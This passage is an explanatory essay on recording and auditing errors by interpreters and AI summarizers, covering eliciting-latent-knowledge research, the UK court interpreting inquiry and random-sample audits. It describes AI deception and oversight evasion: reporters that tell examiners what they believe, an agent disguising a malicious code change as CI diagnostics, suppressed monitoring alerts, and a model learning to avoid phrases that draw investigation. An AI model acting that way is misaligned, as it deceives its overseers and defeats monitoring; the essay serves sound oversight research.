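One remedy is to give the examiners better evidence, such as a scale under the diamond, a second camera or other AI systems that look for tricks. Each addition exposes some thefts that the examiners would otherwise have missed. But the reporter could learn to predict what people would believe after seeing all this evidence, so it would still give the wrong answer about any theft the evidence didn't reveal.

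Another approach is to favour reporters that are simple or need little computation. The system already represents where the diamond is, so reading this off might be easier than working out what a person would conclude. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reply that the system might represent the world in terms very unlike ours, and that translating those terms could take more work than simulating a person.

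Examiners could also look for contradictions by asking many related questions, such as whether the diamond is there and whether someone who walked in could touch it. This would expose a careless reporter, but a good simulation of a person with consistent beliefs would give consistent answers.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but no proposal solved the whole problem.

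The center was looking for a method that would work even in the worst case. But training might not usually produce a human simulator, even if it could. Only experiments can settle this, and the early results are mixed.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used no human answers to search a model's activations for a pattern that was consistent in the way truth is. If the pattern gives a statement a probability of 0.9, it should give the opposite statement about 0.1. The method answered yes-or-no questions somewhat more accurately than the models did when asked directly, and it still worked when the prompt encouraged the model to answer wrongly.

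A person's opinions can follow the same rule as truth. If a character called Alice believes a statement, she normally disbelieves its opposite. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) added such opinions to the prompts and found that the method could predict what Alice thought instead of what was true. This is close to the failure in the diamond example, with Alice in place of the human viewer.

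Mallen and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple probes on the models' activations in prompts without "Bob" and used them on prompts with it. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. So a reporter trained where people know the answers can sometimes give the right answer where the model's own output is wrong. But the researchers had created the errors themselves, and a model that had learned to mislead people for some other reason might represent the correct answers differently.

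Examiners can test a summarizer in a similar way by building cases that would fool an ordinary reader but whose truth the examiners know. For example, they could give the summarizer an agent's log showing that the tests passed and a separate record showing that they never ran. This would catch a summarizer that reports only what an ordinary reader of the log would believe, but not one that has learned what the examiners know, which will still be wrong when something fools the examiners too.

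## Records of known errors

A record of errors made in real work can include mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

Suppose a court office had recorded the *kilo* mistake described earlier. One entry, made in time, could be enough to correct one man's conviction. If the office had twenty similar entries from different trials, it would know to warn its Spanish interpreters about Cuban usage. If most of the twenty came from the same interpreter, the office could stop hiring that person. The office can correct a case without knowing how common the error is, but to remove an interpreter fairly, it has to know how many hearings that person worked, since someone who works every day will collect more complaints than someone equally careless who works once a month.

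### How an error in court gets recorded

An objection during the hearing is the quickest way to record an interpreter's error, because the disputed words and any ruling go straight into the transcript. But the next court to hire the interpreter will probably never see that transcript. A complaint goes to the court service or the company that supplied the interpreter, so other courts can learn of it, though it may not include the exact words.

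Expert review gives the most detail. Someone who knows both languages compares a recording with its translation line by line, which Ito found to be slow.

An appeal produces a public judgment, but appeal judges mostly deal with errors that could have changed the result. Hansard's *Interpreting Services in the Courts (Public Services Committee Report)* (2025), the record of a House of Lords debate, mentions the English case of a Mrs Begum, who won an appeal against a murder conviction in 1985 after it emerged that the interpreter at the trial had not understood the difference between murder and manslaughter.

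### The House of Lords inquiry

Courts and tribunals in England and Wales book interpreters about 17,000 times a month, in more than 150 languages. Private companies have supplied the interpreters since 2012. According to official statistics, only about 1% of bookings lead to a complaint.

The House of Lords Public Services Committee spent much of 2024 examining whether the court interpreting service was good, and published its findings in *Lost in translation* in March 2025. The Ministry of Justice and its main supplier, thebigword, had described a service that nearly always provided an interpreter and attracted few complaints. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, said the overall standard was "not acceptable and not delivering justice". In Counsel's *Disconnect the state of court language services*, one of its witnesses describes interpreters whose spoken English was too poor to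 trust, and one who told a witness which questions to answer. The committee concluded that the service presents "a significant risk to the administration of justice" and that the ministry's data mask the problems, according to the Chartered Institute of Linguists' summary, *Lost in translation House of Lords reports on interpreting in courts*.

The complaint rate is very weak evidence about accuracy. The courts minister's reply of May 2025, *Government response to the Public Services Committee's report* (Sackman, 2025), reports 1,206 complaints in 2024 through the channel for interpreting. Around 2% of them, or about 24, were about the quality of the interpreting. Others were about problems such as unprofessional behaviour and last-minute cancellations.

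A second source of data gives a very different impression. The Language Shop checks interpreters for the ministry, mostly by sending assessors to sit in the public gallery. It attempts to check about 1% of bookings, or 2,000 a year. In the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2024), the company's director, Sam Lingard, says that the pass rate was around 70% when the contract began eight years earlier and is now closer to 85%. If the current failure rate of roughly 15% applied to all 200,000 or so bookings a year, 30,000 would fall below the standard.

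The real number could be much lower or higher, because the assessors don't choose bookings at random. They look for interpreters they haven't assessed recently and for hearings where they are likely to get a result. They don't assess closed hearings, which include many family cases, and they can't properly judge interpreting whispered to a defendant. An interpreter can also fail without changing anybody's evidence. But even if the real number were a hundredth of 30,000, it would still be 12 times the number of complaints about quality.

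### Why so few people complain

Somebody has to notice an error before it can be recorded. The barrister writing in *Counsel* says that lawyers often learned of one only when another speaker of the language was in the room. This was usually an interpreter whom one side had hired for private conversations with its client, and who happened to be listening.

Those who notice an error then have to report it. The Bar Council's witnesses thought the judge should tell court staff to complain, while the judge and the lawyers were all busy trying to keep the case on track. Baroness Morris, who chaired the committee, told the Lords that lawyers and magistrates were bewildered by the idea that they could finish one case at lunchtime, rush to the next and find time to complain in between. Defendants and witnesses can complain only in English or Welsh, though the ministry suggested in its reply that they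 could use Google Translate to read the online information about complaints.

Finally, according to the Ministry of Justice's *A Guide to language interpreter and translation services statistics* (2025), the figures cover "substantiated" complaints and come largely from the suppliers' own systems. A mistranslation is hard to substantiate if nobody recorded the hearing.

Few failures are reported, even when they are obvious. In the last three months of 2023, suppliers failed to fill 3,462 requests for an interpreter, while the ministry recorded 189 complaints of all kinds, so at most one unfilled request in 18 could have led to a complaint. In some of these cases the court may have found a replacement and seen no need to complain, but there is even less reason to complain about a mistranslation that nobody notices.

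If we ignore mistaken complaints and assume no more than one per hearing, the complaint rate is

c = e × n × r,

where e is the share of hearings with a material error, n is the share of those errors that someone notices, and r is the share of noticed errors that someone reports. The invented figures below all give the same result.

| Hearings with a material error (e) | Errors noticed (n) | Noticed errors reported (r) | Complaint rate (c) |
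|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 20% | 1% |
| 4% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 1% |

A complaint rate of 1% is consistent with either a very bad service or a good one. Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. Complaints rose by 83% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, which could mean that interpreting got worse or that more people found the form. If interpreters halved their errors while a publicity campaign doubled the share of errors that people reported, the rate would not change.

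Low reporting also makes complaints less effective at removing bad interpreters. According to CIOL, three complaints in a year are enough to take an interpreter off the ministry's register. Suppose an interpreter makes a material error in 20% of hearings, and 5% of these errors lead to a complaint, as in the first row. An interpreter who works 200 hearings in a year can expect 40 such errors and two complaints, and has about a 32% chance of receiving three or more. With the same error rate but 50 hearings, the chance is about 1%.

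### What the government accepted

The committee made many recommendations, including better pay and a plan for using AI. The table shows what happened to the ones about the record of errors.

| Recommendation | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Make the published data clearer | Accepted, with figures from four separate files to appear together |
| Publish how many assessments find problems, and how serious they are | No commitment until after more discussion |
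| Assess closed hearings and whispered interpreting, using recordings where possible | No commitment to either, but assessments more closely targeted at risk from October 2026 |
| Set out when the people in a case will learn about interpreting problems | Refused, because the ministry tells the court and the judge decides |
| Offer complaint forms in the languages that courts use most | Talks with suppliers |

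In September 2025, *Six-month update on interpreting services in the courts* (Sackman, 2025) still described the talks about complaints in other languages as "early discussions".

The ministry rejected the committee's main conclusion. It argued that interpreter quality had caused no recorded miscarriage of justice since the service began, which suggested that quality was "sufficiently high". When the Lords debated the report on 9 September 2025, Lord Carter of Coles found it somewhat encouraging that the Court of Appeal had not overturned a judgment because of mistranslation in 20 years. Lord Blencathra was less reassured and asked who would know if an interpreter was misinterpreting.

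Lord Blencathra had the better argument, because an appeal requires someone to notice the error and then prove it. A lack of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that interpreting is accurate. The ministry also relied on a recent outside review that found its data to be of good quality, but that review covered the criminal court statistics. According to the ministry's own guide, the interpreter statistics published alongside them have not been through the same assessment.

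The ministry holds a better record but doesn't make it public. Lingard told the committee that his company gives the ministry far more data than the ministry publishes. Baroness Levitt, answering for the government, confirmed that it collects data about quality failures and keeps the data private because they are sensitive.

Thebigword and The Language Shop won new contracts that were due to start in October 2026. Sackman (2026) explains in *Contract award interpreting services in the courts* that The Language Shop will now also review how suppliers handle complaints. Aiming the assessments at risky interpreters should catch more of the bad ones. It will also make the overall pass rate harder to interpret, since a lower rate might only mean that the assessors chose interpreters who were more likely to fail.

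### A drug trial in Osaka

A line-by-line review can reveal far more than a complaint. *Lay judge trials tax interpreters* (The Japan Times, 2010) reports that a German woman sentenced to prison in Osaka for a drug offence appealed on the ground that the interpreting had been poor. This appears to be what researchers call the Beniece case. A scholar who examined the interpreting reported that more than 60% of the content of long statements was mistranslated or missing. The Osaka High Court accepted the scholar's written opinion as evidence and was still considering it in July 2010.

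The figure is alarming, but it applies only to long statements, which are the hardest to remember. In the Toronto police interview that Ito studied, about 10% of the renditions into English contained an error. The first percentage counts lost content, while the second counts whole renditions. Neither measures how much the errors mattered to the question of guilt, so appeal judges need the passages themselves. The conviction may be sound if the lost 60% was mostly repetition, but a single lost sentence about who packed the suitcase could undermine it.

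### Famous mistranslations

Diplomacy has an informal record of errors in the form of popular stories, and the best known conflicts with the historical evidence. In July 1945 the Allies demanded Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration, and the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, reportedly answered with the word *mokusatsu*, which can mean to withhold comment or to treat something with silent contempt. According to the story, translators chose the harsher meaning, and the United States dropped the atomic bomb as a result. But the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa points out in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the order to use the bomb went out on 25 July, the day before the declaration and three days before Suzuki's reply. Suzuki also said that Japan would fight on, so his reply is hard to read as "no comment".

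Another often-cited example is Nikita Khrushchev's remark to Western diplomats in Moscow in 1956, "We will bury you." The interpreter translated the words correctly, but many Western listeners heard a threat of war. Khrushchev was probably boasting that communism would outlive capitalism, since in William Taubman's biography of him the remark follows a claim that history was on the Soviet side. A check of the individual words would not have caught this failure to convey his meaning.

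In a third story, Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, was asked in 1972 about the effects of the French Revolution and replied that it was too early to say. Chas Freeman, the American interpreter on Nixon's trip, said in 2011 that Zhou had been talking about the French protests of 1968, and that the misunderstanding was too appealing for people to want to correct it.

People retell these stories because they are dramatic or funny, and two of the three describe the error incorrectly. All three concern a striking word or remark rather than an omission, although omissions made up half of the errors in the Toronto interview. Training interpreters on such stories would prepare them for ambiguous ultimatums but would not teach them to keep hedges such as "I think".

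### What the AI record contains

Developers have begun to publish accounts of incidents involving their models, but these mainly describe what agents did wrong. OpenAI's report on the suppressed monitoring alerts is an example. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack also describes mistakes by the model that read the transcripts, so it is one of the few public accounts of a summarizer's errors in serious use.

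There appears to be no public register of errors AI summarizers make when describing other models' reasoning. General collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports and public submissions, so they can include a bad summary only after someone has noticed it.

People notice errors much more easily when they can compare the output with the original. In December 2024, an Apple feature that shortened phone notifications showed users a false summary, under the BBC's name, saying that the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC, which could compare the summary with its own headlines, complained, and Apple suspended the feature for news apps the following month. Courts that use AI translation also have people who can read both texts. *Automated Translation Errors in California Courts Raise Concerns* (Chang, 2026) reports that in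 August 2026, 35 legal and community groups called for a halt to AI-generated court translations that a qualified person has not reviewed.

Customers who read a summary of hidden reasoning have nothing to compare it with, so n in the formula is close to zero for most errors of content. They can document only a summary that is missing altogether, as Raina and colleagues did with GPT-5.4, or one that contradicts the model's answer. A register built from customers' reports would therefore contain many empty summaries and few lost hedges, even if lost hedges were far more common. The barrister in *Counsel* raised the same worry about AI interpreters. If no one in court spoke the language, the only clue to a mistake might be the witness's puzzled expression, and a reader of a reasoning summary lacks even that clue.

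### What an entry should contain

An entry is most useful if someone who was not involved can check it. The table fills in the main fields for two errors described earlier, one by a court interpreter and one by the model that METR used.

| Field | Drug case | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | The man says he doesn't even have ten *kilos* | An agent labels a malicious change to the code "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge" |
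| Rendition | Ten kilograms | An account that does not make the deception clear |
| Intermediary | The court interpreter | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Type of error | Substitution | Omission |
| Consequence | A conviction, later reversed | None known, because the investigators caught it |
| How it was found | A more experienced interpreter listened to the tape | The investigators questioned the account |

For a model, the entry also needs the exact version, instructions and settings, as a certificate does. The source passage should include enough surrounding text to make its meaning clear. If two qualified people disagree, as the translators did over *Yo lo hice* and *No lo hice*, the entry should give both readings and mark the error as disputed.

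The last field affects how people can use the register. Errors that came from complaints show what can go wrong, but people can estimate how often it does only if the errors came from a random check and the register also lists the renditions that passed.

### Checking a random sample

In a random check, every summary has a known chance of selection, whether or not anyone has complained about it. Suppose an auditor picks 400 summaries at random from a million, compares each with its source and finds a material error in 20. The estimated error rate is 5%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is between about 3% and 8%. The auditor couldn't calculate such a range from complaints, however many there were, without guessing n and r.

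The accuracy of the measured error rate still depends on the accuracy of the comparison. If the auditor catches only 80% of the errors, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of about 6%. Planting known errors can show how many the auditor misses.

An auditor can also check suspicious summaries more often, as The Language Shop will do with interpreters, and still get a fair estimate. For example, if 500 of 10,000 summaries look risky, perhaps because they are very short, the auditor could check 250 of these and 250 of the other 9,500.

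| Group | Summaries | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 250 | 50 (20%) | 100 |
| Other | 9,500 | 250 | 5 (2%) | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 55 (11%) | 290 (2.9%) |

The raw error rate of 11% is far too high because the auditor looked where errors were likely. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 2.9%. Most of the estimated errors are in summaries that looked fine, so a register limited to suspicious summaries would have missed them. The estimate for that group is based on only five errors, so the auditor should check more of it before relying on the total.

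When a provider hides the reasoning, it has to supply the sources. An outsider should choose which summaries to check after the summarizer has written them, for instance by drawing serial numbers at random, so that neither the model nor the company can take extra care over those summaries. The provider must keep every source until the draw. If it can't produce one, the auditor should report the gap and not simply replace that summary with another, since the missing sources may not be typical.

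### The risks of publishing errors

A convincing entry quotes the source, which may contain a customer's medical history or a company's unreleased code. Removing names often isn't enough, because the details of an unusual case can identify the person. Court records raise the same problem, especially those from closed family hearings. Providers also object to revealing raw reasoning, so OpenAI limited the quotations in METR's public report.

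One compromise is to let independent auditors see complete entries and to publish the number of summaries checked, the number and types of errors, and invented examples of each type. The public would have to trust the auditors about individual cases but could see the error rate and how it changes. The British ministry could do much the same with its assessments without naming any interpreters.

If a developer trains its next summarizer on the published errors, the summarizer may stop making them, which is one purpose of a register. But those errors are then useless for testing it, and it may have learned to avoid only the kinds of mistakes that checkers catch. The register should therefore keep some entries private for later tests, and auditors should draw a new random sample after each update.

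If a register of known errors shows which phrases in a model's reasoning led people to investigate, training that model on the register could teach it to avoid those phrases without changing its behaviour. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving the register out of the model's training data, though they can't easily exclude every news story and forum post that quotes it.
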